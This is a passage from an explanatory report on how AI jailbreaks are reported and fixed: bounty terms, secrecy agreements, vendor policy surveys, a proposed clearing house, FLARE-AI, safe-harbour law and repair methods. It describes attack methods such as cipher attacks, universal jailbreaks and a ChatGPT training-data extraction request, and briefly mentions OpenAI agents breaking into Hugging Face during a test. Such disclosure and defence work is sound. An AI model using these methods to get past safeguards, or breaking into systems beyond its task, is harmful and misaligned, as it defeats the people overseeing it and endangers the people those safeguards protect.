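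The two bodies advised that participants should know exactly what counts as success. The developer should review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it already knows about before asking strangers to look for more. It should also make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique identifier and providing tools for copying and sharing it. The two bodies added that having a programme does not by itself make a model safer.

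The magazine's headline about the NCSC supporting "public disclosure" is easy to misread. The agencies welcomed programmes that take reports from outsiders, but left open how public those programmes should be, what incentives participants need, and how companies might cooperate on attacks that transfer from one model to another. A company can therefore follow all the advice and still forbid its testers to publish anything.

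### What each company accepts

Three programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of jailbreaks. The companies publish the terms of the two biology programmes on their websites. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the terms of the cyber programme and the position on telling other companies about a jailbreak.

| | Anthropic, biology | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Universal jailbreaks that beat its classifiers on set biological questions | Universal jailbreaks that beat its biosafety challenge, starting with GPT-5.6 | Jailbreaks that get help with cyberattacks from Claude Fable 5 |
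| Open to | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Payment | Up to $35,000 | $50,000, possibly less for partial success | None |
| Secrecy agreement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publishing | Only with consent, even after a fix | Findings fall under the agreement | Allowed once the timing is agreed |
| Telling other affected companies | Not clearly allowed | Not clearly allowed | Allowed |

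The secrecy terms are broad. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to reveal any jailbreak, the test questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models or the names of other participants. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever they submit, indefinitely, for its research and "related purposes". OpenAI's terms, set out in April in its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under the agreement. Read literally, that includes findings that OpenAI declines to pay for.

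Both programmes are also narrower than their critics suggest. Anthropic's current terms cover biological threats, and OpenAI dropped chemistry from its description between 2025 and 2026, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both programmes as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak would probably work on biology too, but one that defeats only the chemical safeguards would fall outside both programmes.

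OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, but jailbreaks are out of scope. The programme mainly rewards flaws in AI agents, such as planted text that takes over a user's agent and makes it leak data, if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The requirement for remediation steps is close to the reason OpenAI gave in 2024 for excluding jailbreaks.

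According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, which cover conventional problems such as stolen company data and broken logins. xAI directs people who find problems with its models to a safety email address, and Google relies on the feedback buttons in its products.

### Anthropic's two sets of rules

Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic announced the cyber programme around 1 July 2026, after the US government had cut off access to Claude Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this explains the difference in terms, and the timing is consistent with their view. They argue that the company badly needed to show it handled cyber reports credibly, and that nobody was putting similar pressure on it over biology.

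Another possible explanation is that an answer about how to make a pathogen more dangerous stays dangerous for decades, while much cyberattack help concerns particular software bugs that somebody can patch. That would be a sensible reason to treat the answers differently, but a much weaker reason to stop a tester from mentioning, a year later, that a jailbreak once existed. The two programmes that pay are also the two that require silence, so the companies may regard silence as part of what they are buying. Three programmes are too few to tell these explanations apart.

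Anthropic is also more relaxed about ordinary security flaws. Under its general security bounty, it supports researchers' right to publish, although it wants to agree the timing and give written confirmation before anyone else hears about the flaw. A researcher who finds a way into Anthropic's servers therefore has a clearer right to publish than one who gets past its biological safeguards through the separate bounty for doing so. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic also asks anyone who finds a vulnerability affecting several AI services to report it separately to each organisation, which can include its competitors.

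### Why most companies leave jailbreaks out

In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) of the University of Edinburgh looked at how common these exclusions are. They took 264 companies from the AI product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and searched for each one's disclosure policy on bounty platforms, through search engines and on its own site. They found no reporting channel for 96 companies, or 36%. Another 40% ran paid bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 21 companies offered little more than a contact such as an email address.

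Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers read those closely and recorded which flaws each company accepted:

| Type of flaw | Policies accepting it | Policies excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Made-up facts ("hallucinations") | 1 | 6 |

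The paper's 27% jailbreak figure therefore rests on 11 companies, and one change of mind would move it to 36%. The policies also date from 2025 or earlier, and what companies promised may differ from what they do. The makers of Cursor, a programming tool, had fixed AI flaws even though their policy did not mention them. Still, the policies show fairly clearly that companies mostly accept reports of flaws that expose their customers' data or their own property, and are much less keen on reports that their product said something harmful.

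The most common reason companies gave for excluding any kind of AI flaw was that it had no demonstrable effect on security (eight instances), followed by the claim that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Meta was among those objecting that some results "cannot consistently be reproduced". The reason people usually discuss, that the flaw is impossible to patch, appeared only twice.

One of Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks is that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. The vulnerability team exists to protect customers from attackers who exploit ordinary bugs, but in a jailbreak the customer is the attacker, and any victim may never have used the product. Google has also said that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible, and that dealing with them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods let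 a company block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

Even if Google is right, its reasons are decent grounds only for refusing to pay a bounty for each jailbreak or to promise a fix within 90 days. They don't justify giving researchers nowhere to describe their methods, since the people doing the long-term work would presumably like to read about them. OpenAI gave much the same reason in 2024 but still collected reports through a form so that its researchers could use them to improve the model.

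Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting channels Google does offer. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but gets no acknowledgement and cannot track the report. There is also a form for reporting illegal content, but Google states that filling it in does not guarantee any action. Both are designed for complaints about a single answer, with no room to explain how to get many more like it. This is probably adequate for the huge number of trivial complaints Google must receive.

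### What happened to people who reported

Thomas Rivasseau of McGill University, who wrote *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* alone, contacted three companies in the spring of 2026. He first tried unsuccessfully to use Anthropic's user-safety address, then sent a detailed report on two Claude models to the one company researcher who answered his emails, who agreed to pass it to the right teams. OpenAI's support staff replied within days, and he sent them a full transcript. He sent Google two reports with details and screenshots on 20 May through Gemini's reporting function, but received no reply.

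Anthropic's biology bounty was open to applications at the time, and one of his results included instructions for a biological weapon. But if he had joined, he would have needed the company's consent to publish any jailbreak he submitted, and academics have to publish. When a bounty is the main way to report, researchers must either risk losing the paper or write to a general inbox.

His reports may still have had some effect. He had recommended a change to what users could switch off, and Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, was the first Anthropic model to include it. He wrote that he would like to believe his report played a part. By 5 June, a Gemini model he had tested was also giving shorter and less detailed harmful answers. Either company might have made its changes for other reasons, and he had no way of finding out. He plans to release his code only once it no longer works, so he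 needed to know whether the flaw was fixed. A short reply would have told him.

Barton-Cooper had a worse experience with xAI. In October 2025 he wrote to the company's safety address for model problems to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. He received only an automated response.

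Good connections help only up to a point. Gleave's organisation works for many of the leading developers and he knows people at others, yet he found that companies dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for changing safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. Both men have had to contact staff personally to get findings noticed. The problem is older than chatbots. Piao and colleagues mention an earlier academic team that told several makers of commercial language software about a weakness their products shared, got little response, and found that most had not fixed it.

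Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company that documents a risk may be creating evidence of its own negligence, so its lawyers might prefer that nobody acknowledge an alarming email. This is possible, but there is no direct evidence for it in xAI's case. An overworked or neglected inbox would look the same from outside. All these accounts come from the people who sent the reports, and a researcher who got a quick answer and a fix has less reason to write about it.

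### Objections to the secrecy agreements

The most basic objection is that the agreements never expire. A traditional embargo ends after a few months whether or not the vendor is happy, whereas Anthropic's restriction continues after the company has fixed the problem. Anthropic says only that the agreement protects the programme's confidentiality, and OpenAI gives no reason on its programme pages. Neither company appears to have answered the objection in public. They could reply that close variants may still work after the reported prompts are blocked, so even an old jailbreak would help attackers find new ones. That is a fair reason to keep the prompts private, but not to stop researchers from saying only that somebody beat the classifiers in March and that the company responded in April.

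Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the secrecy agreements do more for the companies' reputations than for public safety. They may be right about the effect, since customers and governments cannot learn how often testers succeed or how long repairs take. It is harder to say whether reputation is the motive, because such agreements have recently spread through ordinary software bounties too, and they themselves think the AI companies adopted the practice from there.

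More immediately, the ban on sharing can stop people from warning other companies. Someone who finds a jailbreak that also works on those companies' models may be unable to tell them without risking a breach of contract. The closest thing to a solution is an information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Under it, the companies could pass the finding on themselves. Nobody outside knows how often they do, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish figures. They also want testers to be free to tell governments.

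Testers also have little protection if they disagree with the company's verdict. Anthropic awards bounties on its "sole criteria and discretion", using an internal scale for how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies like to advertise how well their models withstand testing, which gives them a reason to underrate a successful attack. Anthropic has since helped to draft a public severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, but it has not published the one it uses for biology. Commenters on the Hacker News forum made a similar complaint about OpenAI's April programme, saying that someone whose submission OpenAI rejects has no recourse and still has to keep quiet.

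Some of the people the companies want are therefore staying away. One commenter said the subject matched their interests, but that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, sees no reason to sign an NDA just to tell a company about its own faults, especially when payment is not guaranteed.

Signing is voluntary, as the companies can point out, and people who decline now have another good way to report cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5. For biology jailbreaks they mostly do not, so people who find one usually have to choose between signing an agreement with no end date, writing to an inbox where they may get no reply, and publishing.

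Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement, alongside an independent clearing house for reports. The agreement would cover harmful answers and complete prompts, and would let researchers describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the flaw or a set period had passed. Companies would keep nearly everything that their best argument requires. The agreement would ask little of academics beyond what careful ones already do voluntarily. Schwarz and Owiredu-Ashley both withheld their most dangerous wording, though no contract required it.

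## Reporting through an independent coordinator, with legal protection

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' chatbots has to report it to each company separately, on that company's terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a third-party clearing house that would collect jailbreak reports from users and outside researchers and pass each one to every company concerned. They model it on CERT/CC because no software vendor that works through CERT/CC owns a flaw or can suppress it indefinitely.

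The clearing house would have four jobs:

1. It would accept reports about released models all year round, after checking who the sender is and getting them to sign the narrow kind of secrecy agreement that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to adopt.
2. It would grade every jailbreak on one scale, drawn up with the companies' input, and outside specialists would check whether the answers were as dangerous as they looked.
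3. It would notify all the affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a single embargo of limited length. It would also help the companies share defences, for example by hosting data for training classifiers.
4. When the embargo ended, it would help the finder publish and pay a bounty from the companies' money. It would also release figures on how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how serious they were and how long the company took to fix them.

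A finder cannot easily arrange a single embargo alone. If she negotiates with four companies separately, she may end up with four publication dates, and the earliest one helps people attack the companies still working on a fix. Outsiders could use a clearing house's figures to see which companies fix jailbreaks quickly, which they cannot find out now. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also think the clearing house would give regulators a basis for compulsory repair deadlines. That prospect may discourage some companies from taking part.

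### From vulnerabilities to flaws

A coordinator needs an agreed definition of what people should report. The CVE system recognises the same three kinds of damage as CVSS, so it has no obvious place for a chatbot that gives dangerous instructions. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed the word "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope a developer has defined for its model. Developers would state these in the model card, the document that describes a model to its users, so that a reporter and a company could refer to it when they disagree about whether something is a flaw.

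Reporters and vendors would often need someone to settle disputes, because everyone expects a statistical model to make some mistakes. In Cattell and colleagues' example of a spam filter, one unwanted email getting through is little evidence of a flaw, but an easy method of getting any email through is worth reporting. Many cases fall in between, where a reporter can make an ordinary error rate look scandalous and a vendor can dismiss a real flaw as ordinary error. Cattell and colleagues therefore wanted an independent panel to settle disputes and automatic checks to reproduce reported failures. A universal jailbreak is one of the easier cases to judge, since it is by definition a method.

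Their definition covers only unexpected behaviour, though, and some companies in the Edinburgh survey excluded AI flaws because the model was behaving as expected. A company that admits its refusals are unreliable could exclude any jailbreak for the same reason. FLARE-AI, a reporting system released in July 2026, uses a broader definition. It counts as a flaw any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not the company expected it. For this definition, Longpre and colleagues drew on Cattell's work and on a 2025 paper by Longpre and others about third-party flaw reporting.

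The panel has been tried once, at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024, where participants received model cards, filed statistical evidence through a dedicated platform and took disputes to independent adjudicators. Longpre's team thinks this demonstrated that the approach is feasible at scale. The trial is weaker evidence about what happens when a panel rules against a company that never agreed to have one.

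### Filing a report with FLARE-AI

The FLARE-AI paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, first surveys twelve reporting systems run by AI companies, security organisations and databases of AI failures. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and nine had some way of making reports public. Eight had a process for coordinating with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues saw little sign of AI developers alerting their competitors. Only CERT/CC's form and Google's asked whether the finder had published or was about to, although recipients called this critical for deciding what to deal with first.

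Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academics and nine people from AI developers. Security researchers tested prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. They wanted a short form, because a long one would put people off, while the organisations that receive reports wanted plenty of detail. The team settled on a form with up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory.

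Suppose a doctoral student finds a way of disguising requests that gets three companies' chatbots, and one open-weight model, to answer most of a set of dangerous chemistry questions. FLARE-AI first asks her three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the flaw involve child sexual abuse material?
- Has it already caused harm?
- Could somebody with bad intentions use it?

She answers no, no and yes, so the system classifies her report as a vulnerability. If the jailbreak had already hurt somebody, it would be an incident, and a danger that no attacker could exploit would be a hazard.

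She can leave out her contact details. She has to identify the systems by more than a name such as "Claude" or "Gemini", because developers told the team that they need the version, the country and whether the user reached the model through a website, an API or another company's product. The form then shows her which company policies the behaviour may breach. The team changed the heading of this part from "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" after hearing that the old one implied the reporter was admitting wrongdoing.

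Next she marks the kinds of harm that could result, rates their severity for individuals and society, and describes what happened. She can add files, her success rate, steps to reproduce the jailbreak, and identifiers that let a company find her conversations in its logs. She can also say when and where she plans to publish.

At the end, FLARE-AI produces a file in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. She can download it without sending it to anyone, and the system keeps no central copy. She can also send it directly to recipients from a list of suggestions, which includes the developers of the systems she named, security agencies, coordinators such as CERT/CC, and public databases of AI flaws. She chooses the four developers and CERT/CC but leaves out the databases. FLARE-AI converts the report into each recipient's layout and delivers it through an automatic connection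 or by email.

After that, she is in roughly the same position as Rivasseau with his cipher attacks, except that she has filled in one form instead of four. One company may reply that jailbreaks are out of scope, another may invite her to apply for a bounty that requires a secrecy agreement, and a third may not reply. Each company decides for itself how serious the jailbreak is. CERT/CC could negotiate on her behalf if it takes the case.

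The clearing house would go further by having chemists check the answers, giving the jailbreak one grade and telling all four developers on the same day. If one of them did nothing, the published figures would show it. The embargo would do little for existing copies of the open-weight model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call FLARE-AI a concrete first step towards their institution, but note that it depends on companies choosing to engage. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or quicker fixes, and its developers list this as future work.

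### What the tester risks

The student has probably broken three companies' rules before she opens the form. Their terms of use forbid seeking harmful answers, and most make no clear exception for research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes the possible consequences.

The most likely penalty is losing an account. OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have reportedly all suspended accounts during public-interest research. An artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem" repeatedly lost access without warning or explanation. The artist spent hundreds of dollars replacing the accounts, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses. An academic who loses an account may have to stop several unrelated projects, and a jailbreak that works on several companies' chatbots puts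 several accounts at risk at once.

A lawsuit is less likely but more frightening. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted work. It is unclear how far either law applies to a jailbreak, since the student typed text into an ordinary account. However, OpenAI had already argued that the New York Times's research into its model amounted to hacking, when it tried to get the newspaper's copyright suit dismissed. AI companies had actually suspended accounts, as Longpre and colleagues describe, whereas the fear of lawsuits came mostly from earlier cases involving software and social media.

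In many places it is illegal to possess child sexual abuse material, including synthetic images, whatever the reason. Someone who tests whether an image generator will produce it may commit an offence if the test succeeds, and another by attaching the evidence to a report. Only one of the twelve systems in the FLARE-AI survey gave reporters any guidance about this. FLARE-AI stops such reports at the first step and directs people to specialised authorities. Some child-safety experts had suggested also accepting sanitised reports that name the model and the risk without describing the material, but FLARE-AI blocks those too.

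Longpre and colleagues also listed less visible effects in 2024. Some researchers studied milder attacks than they wanted to, and others shared sensitive results only with close contacts. This evidence came from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, who had all chosen to do the research anyway. As the authors acknowledged, it leaves out people who were too worried to start, so it may understate the problem.

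### Promises of safe harbour

They proposed that companies make two promises. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. It would treat their testing as authorised, waive conflicting parts of its terms of use, and confirm their good faith if somebody else sued them. Under the technical safe harbour, the company would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would explain its decisions, hear appeals and reinstate anyone suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

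The most important condition is that a company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith, because a company that can decide this alone after the fact has promised little protection. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision in their protections for security researchers.

An attacker could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on what people did, so somebody who misused the chatbot's answers or never reported the flaw would not qualify. A court can take months to examine the evidence, but a company that sees two hundred blocked requests in one evening has to decide quickly whether to cut the user off. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities and non-profits could vet researchers beforehand and give them traceable access, with each institution responsible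 for misuse by its own people. The companies would lose little by this, but independent researchers such as Schwarz and Owiredu-Ashley might have to find a sponsor.

Researchers can also make good faith easier to prove by publishing their disclosure rules in advance. Transluce, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, does this in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. The policy provides for advance notice to developers about universal jailbreaks and other severe weaknesses, while leaving Transluce free to publish its research. A standard from the AI Evaluator Forum requires evaluators to have such a policy.

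Current protection is patchy. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, but Longpre and colleagues still found its scope ambiguous. Two years later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave warned that safe harbours still may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from the security programmes that provide the protections. People in the biology bounties have permission to test, but had to sign secrecy agreements to get it. Anyone can report through Anthropic's cyber channel, but only about one model.

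The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a promise not to retaliate against independent outside evaluators who meet its conditions. Signing the code is voluntary, and the promise applies only to developers that sign. A student who tests three chatbots on her own initiative may also have to show that she counts as an evaluator.

National laws vary. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, notes that the policy does not bind courts, private litigants or the states. The policy also concerns research into security flaws, so a prosecutor could question whether a chatbot's harmful answer counts as one. Researchers already want a new copyright exemption that covers work on AI trustworthiness, and the next chance to seek one comes when the US Copyright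 Office opens its three-yearly review in October 2027.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no statutory defence for security researchers, although the country's AI Security Institute encourages companies to invite reports of safeguard bypasses. A British campaign for reform says that Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Malta, Portugal and the United States all protect researchers. The inclusion of the United States suggests that the list counts some fairly weak protections.

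No company can promise immunity from criminal law, so Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to issue guidance and, where appropriate, legislate for tests that produce illegal material. A coordinator can't promise it either. Safe harbour is not one of the clearing house's four jobs, so the student could get a fair grade, a reasonable embargo and a bounty and still lose her accounts. The simplest improvement would be to require companies to make both safe-harbour promises as a condition of membership.

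### Who would pay, and who would have to act

The companies would fund the bounties, and they are the obvious source of money for staff, specialists and secure storage too. A company that dislikes its published figures could then threaten to stop paying. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want standards that no single vendor controls, but several vendors who share an interest in favourable figures would be harder to resist than one. Gleave's organisation already tests models for developers and governments, so it would be a natural candidate for the grading work. That is no reason to reject the proposal, but a new body would need rules about graders who also work for the companies they grade.

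The clearing house could face a heavy workload. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, a study that one of them worked on combined simple, public techniques to attack four frontier models and found dozens or even hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of them. Experts at the AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every harmful cyber request they tried, according to *Policy Pulse*. Security researchers also warned the FLARE-AI team that near-identical reports could flood a reporting system. Unless the clearing house grouped variants of the same method, its count of jailbreaks per model would depend partly on how finely people split up their submissions.

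Companies would have no duty to act on the reports the clearing house sent them. Existing legal duties mostly concern incidents, and even those have gaps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test, did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. A student's jailbreak that hurt nobody is even less likely to meet it. The clearing house would have to rely on publication, as CERT/CC does. Publication puts pressure on companies that sell to cautious customers, but much less on a company that doesn't answer a report about chemical weapons.

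### What the companies already share

The large American developers already have part of this system. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, which the Forum has since piloted among all six. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats from people trying to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, which fits the Forum's concern to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

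The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an earlier progress update, reported that members had exchanged "jailbreak repositories" and that this had helped their safety work. It gave no counts and no example of a jailbreak that one company fixed because another had shared it. The Forum plans to bring in other frontier developers, but its executive director, Meserole (2026), did not include SpaceXAI among the six members he listed in testimony to Congress in June. He described the Forum as an "industry-supported non-profit".

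If the student reported her jailbreak to OpenAI, the Forum might pass it to Google and Meta within days without her ever knowing. The agreement doesn't give her credit or a publication date, and it doesn't help developers outside the group. The public has only the companies' word that the system works.

The Forum also argues for keeping sharing separate from public reporting, because companies will share less if they fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or an advantage for competitors. It warns against sharing schemes that inadvertently trigger reporting obligations, and the clearing house would come close to being one, since it would notify governments and publish each model's record. The objection is weaker for jailbreaks, because outsiders would supply them and the companies' candour would matter much less. It is stronger where the clearing house needs something from the companies,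 such as training data or an honest date for a fix. The clearing house could handle outsiders' reports and leave exchanges of defences to the Forum.

They could also rate jailbreaks on one scale. The Forum has published a draft, and Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reported that the Forum was taking comments on it until 21 December. So far the draft covers only jailbreaks that elicit help with cyberattacks.

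### A store of working jailbreaks

A clearing house would hold working jailbreaks for many of the leading chatbots, including some jailbreaks that nobody had fixed yet, which would give criminals and intelligence agencies a reason to break in. Longpre and colleagues recognise this danger in their own field, and it is one reason why FLARE-AI leaves reports with the person who wrote them. That reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the student's report then sits in five organisations' systems, and the least secure may be an ordinary inbox. FLARE-AI is also designed to give full technical details only to developers, while incident databases receive only the public information.

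The clearing house could not avoid storing prompts in the same way, since its staff would need them to check that a jailbreak works, and it would host shared data for training classifiers. CERT/CC runs a similar risk by holding details of unpatched software flaws. But a software flaw becomes much less useful to attackers once people install the patch, while an old jailbreak may remain useful. The clearing house could delete the prompts at the end of each embargo and keep only the grade, the dates and a general description, but companies that wanted to train classifiers on them would then have to keep their own copies.

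## Whether a reported jailbreak can be fixed

A chatbot company can respond to a jailbreak report in three ways, all of which get called a fix. It can block the exact prompts in the report, block the method that produced them, or remove the weakness in the model that lets the method work. A researcher who agrees to wait 90 days for a fix should ask which one the company means. Ninety days is far longer than anyone needs to block a list of prompts, but it may be too short to remove the weakness, if anyone knows how to do that.

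### Blocking the examples

The quickest response is a filter rule that refuses any request containing the reported text. An engineer can write one in an hour, and a company that runs its own model can deploy it the same day. A rule that matches one long string of nonsense will almost never block a legitimate user. But many jailbreaks are in ordinary English, and if engineers loosen a rule to catch near copies of one, it soon starts blocking legitimate requests from novelists and students.

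The researcher can check in a few minutes whether the company has only blocked the reported prompt. She sends that prompt again, then a version with some of the words changed. If only the altered version works, the company has blocked the example without fixing the weakness.

She has to repeat each test, though, because chatbots answer partly at random. If she sends a prompt $n$ times and gets only refusals, the highest success rate $p$ she can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, satisfies

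$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

If a chatbot refuses a reported jailbreak 30 times in a row, the 95% upper limit on the jailbreak's success rate is still about 10%. An attacker with that success rate who tried ten times would have a 63% chance of getting an answer. It takes about 300 refusals to bring the limit down to 1%, and a researcher who sends 300 harmful requests may well lose her account.

### Blocking the method

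A company usually blocks a jailbreak method by training a classifier to recognise it. Engineers collect the reported prompts and generate many variants, often by having another language model rewrite them. They add legitimate requests that look similar, train the classifier on both, and run it on ordinary traffic to see how many harmless requests it would stop. Companies seldom publish how long a particular repair took, but the work plausibly takes days or weeks, much of it spent keeping the classifier from blocking harmless requests.

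Blocking a jailbreak can also block many legitimate requests. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, 1,000 of which use the jailbreak. A classifier that catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 0.1% of everything else will stop 950 attacks and about 10,000 legitimate requests, so more than nine in ten blocked requests will be legitimate. A company may accept that to prevent help with biological weapons, where one successful attack could be catastrophic, but not to stop a jailbreak that produces insulting jokes. It can also block fewer legitimate requests by applying the strict classifier only to dangerous subjects, or by sending flagged requests to a slower second check.

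A classifier may also learn to recognise the disguise instead of the harmful request. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) warn in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that developers can achieve resistance by training a system to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request is benign. If the attack used encoded text, for example, the company's chatbot might refuse all encoded text. That could be sensible if few customers need to use it, but it doesn't mean the system can recognise a request for a poison however it is disguised.

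Outside researchers can test whether a repair blocks the jailbreak method and whether it makes the model refuse harmless requests. For the first test, they write new variants that the company has never received and compare the success rate with the rate before the report. For the second, they put harmless requests into the same disguise and count the refusals. These tests take more work than resending one prompt, and the researchers need a record of how the model behaved before the change because they can't test the old version of a closed model.

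### Removing the weakness

The most thorough response is to change the model to remove the weakness the attack exploits. For most jailbreaks, this means closing gaps in the model's learned tendency to refuse, usually by further training on examples that include attacks. Retraining and retesting a large model can take weeks or months, so companies have good reason to save such changes for the next release. Retraining is also the hardest repair to contain, because it can change how the model answers questions unrelated to the attack, whereas a filter rule affects only the requests it matches.

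CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, examined machine-learning flaws in general and found that patches often fix a flaw only partly, and are either expensive or significantly reduce performance. It concluded that vendors may be unable or unwilling to patch, so disclosures should emphasise ways to reduce the damage. MLCommons, the consortium behind the jailbreak benchmark, similarly says that nobody can prevent jailbreaks completely, but developers can make them rarer and less harmful.

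A researcher can't confirm from outside that a weakness is gone, because other attacks may still work even if hers fails. Even an exhaustive set of known tests can miss a weakness that the right attack would reveal, as happened with ChatGPT in 2023 (described below). Government testers can see more than a doctoral student, who has to infer how the safeguards work from the chatbot's refusals. According to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute's staff non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

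### How patch-and-reveal works

A company that receives forty working prompts and a publication date will naturally start by blocking those prompts. This is easy, and after rerunning them to confirm that they fail, the company can truthfully tell journalists that the reported attacks no longer work. But once the paper is published, readers can use its method to create new prompts, which work because no rule matches them. This pattern, patch-and-reveal, was especially likely with the 2023 suffix attacks because anyone with the code could generate more suffixes.

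A company that blocks the published examples may be acting in good faith. Doing so stops people who copy a prompt from a news story, and they are probably most numerous in the first few days. It becomes a problem if the company then closes the report.

Software has the same problem in a milder form. The blog post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, which Milad Nasr and his colleagues wrote to accompany a 2023 paper, distinguishes vulnerabilities from exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw that somebody could attack, and an exploit is a particular attack on it. Their example is a website that builds database commands by pasting in whatever the user types, so a visitor can enter a command in place of a username and delete the customer records. A firewall that drops any request containing that command stops this attack, but other attacks can do the same damage. The lasting repair is to keep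 the user's text separate from the commands.

Web developers can easily fix many security flaws at their source, but nobody knows how to do the same for a chatbot's refusals. A company that blocks only the examples in a jailbreak report may therefore be neglecting a better repair, or it may have tried to build a classifier and found that it blocked too many customers. Outsiders can't easily tell which.

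A researcher can at least make a superficial repair easier to spot by testing it the way machine-learning researchers test a model, on examples kept out of its training. She sends the company half her prompts and runs the other half shortly before publication. If the reported prompts now fail 95% of the time and the unreported ones still work as well as ever, she can publish both figures. Withholding half the prompts for a hand-written jailbreak leaves the company fewer examples to train on, which is a real drawback, but an automatic method can produce enough for both purposes.

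### Two disclosures that produced a definite change

In two well-known cases, academics reported an attack on a closed model, and the company made a specific change that stopped the attack or made it harder. The researchers were trying to extract information, not harmful instructions, so neither attack was a typical jailbreak. Several people, including Nasr and Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, worked on both.

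The first concerned text that ChatGPT had memorised. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found a simple but odd request that made the chatbot drop its usual style and print passages from its training data, sometimes with real email addresses and phone numbers. It printed training data about 150 times more often than in normal use. To check that the chatbot wasn't inventing the text, they compared its output with about nine terabytes of web text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). They recovered more than ten thousand examples for about $200.

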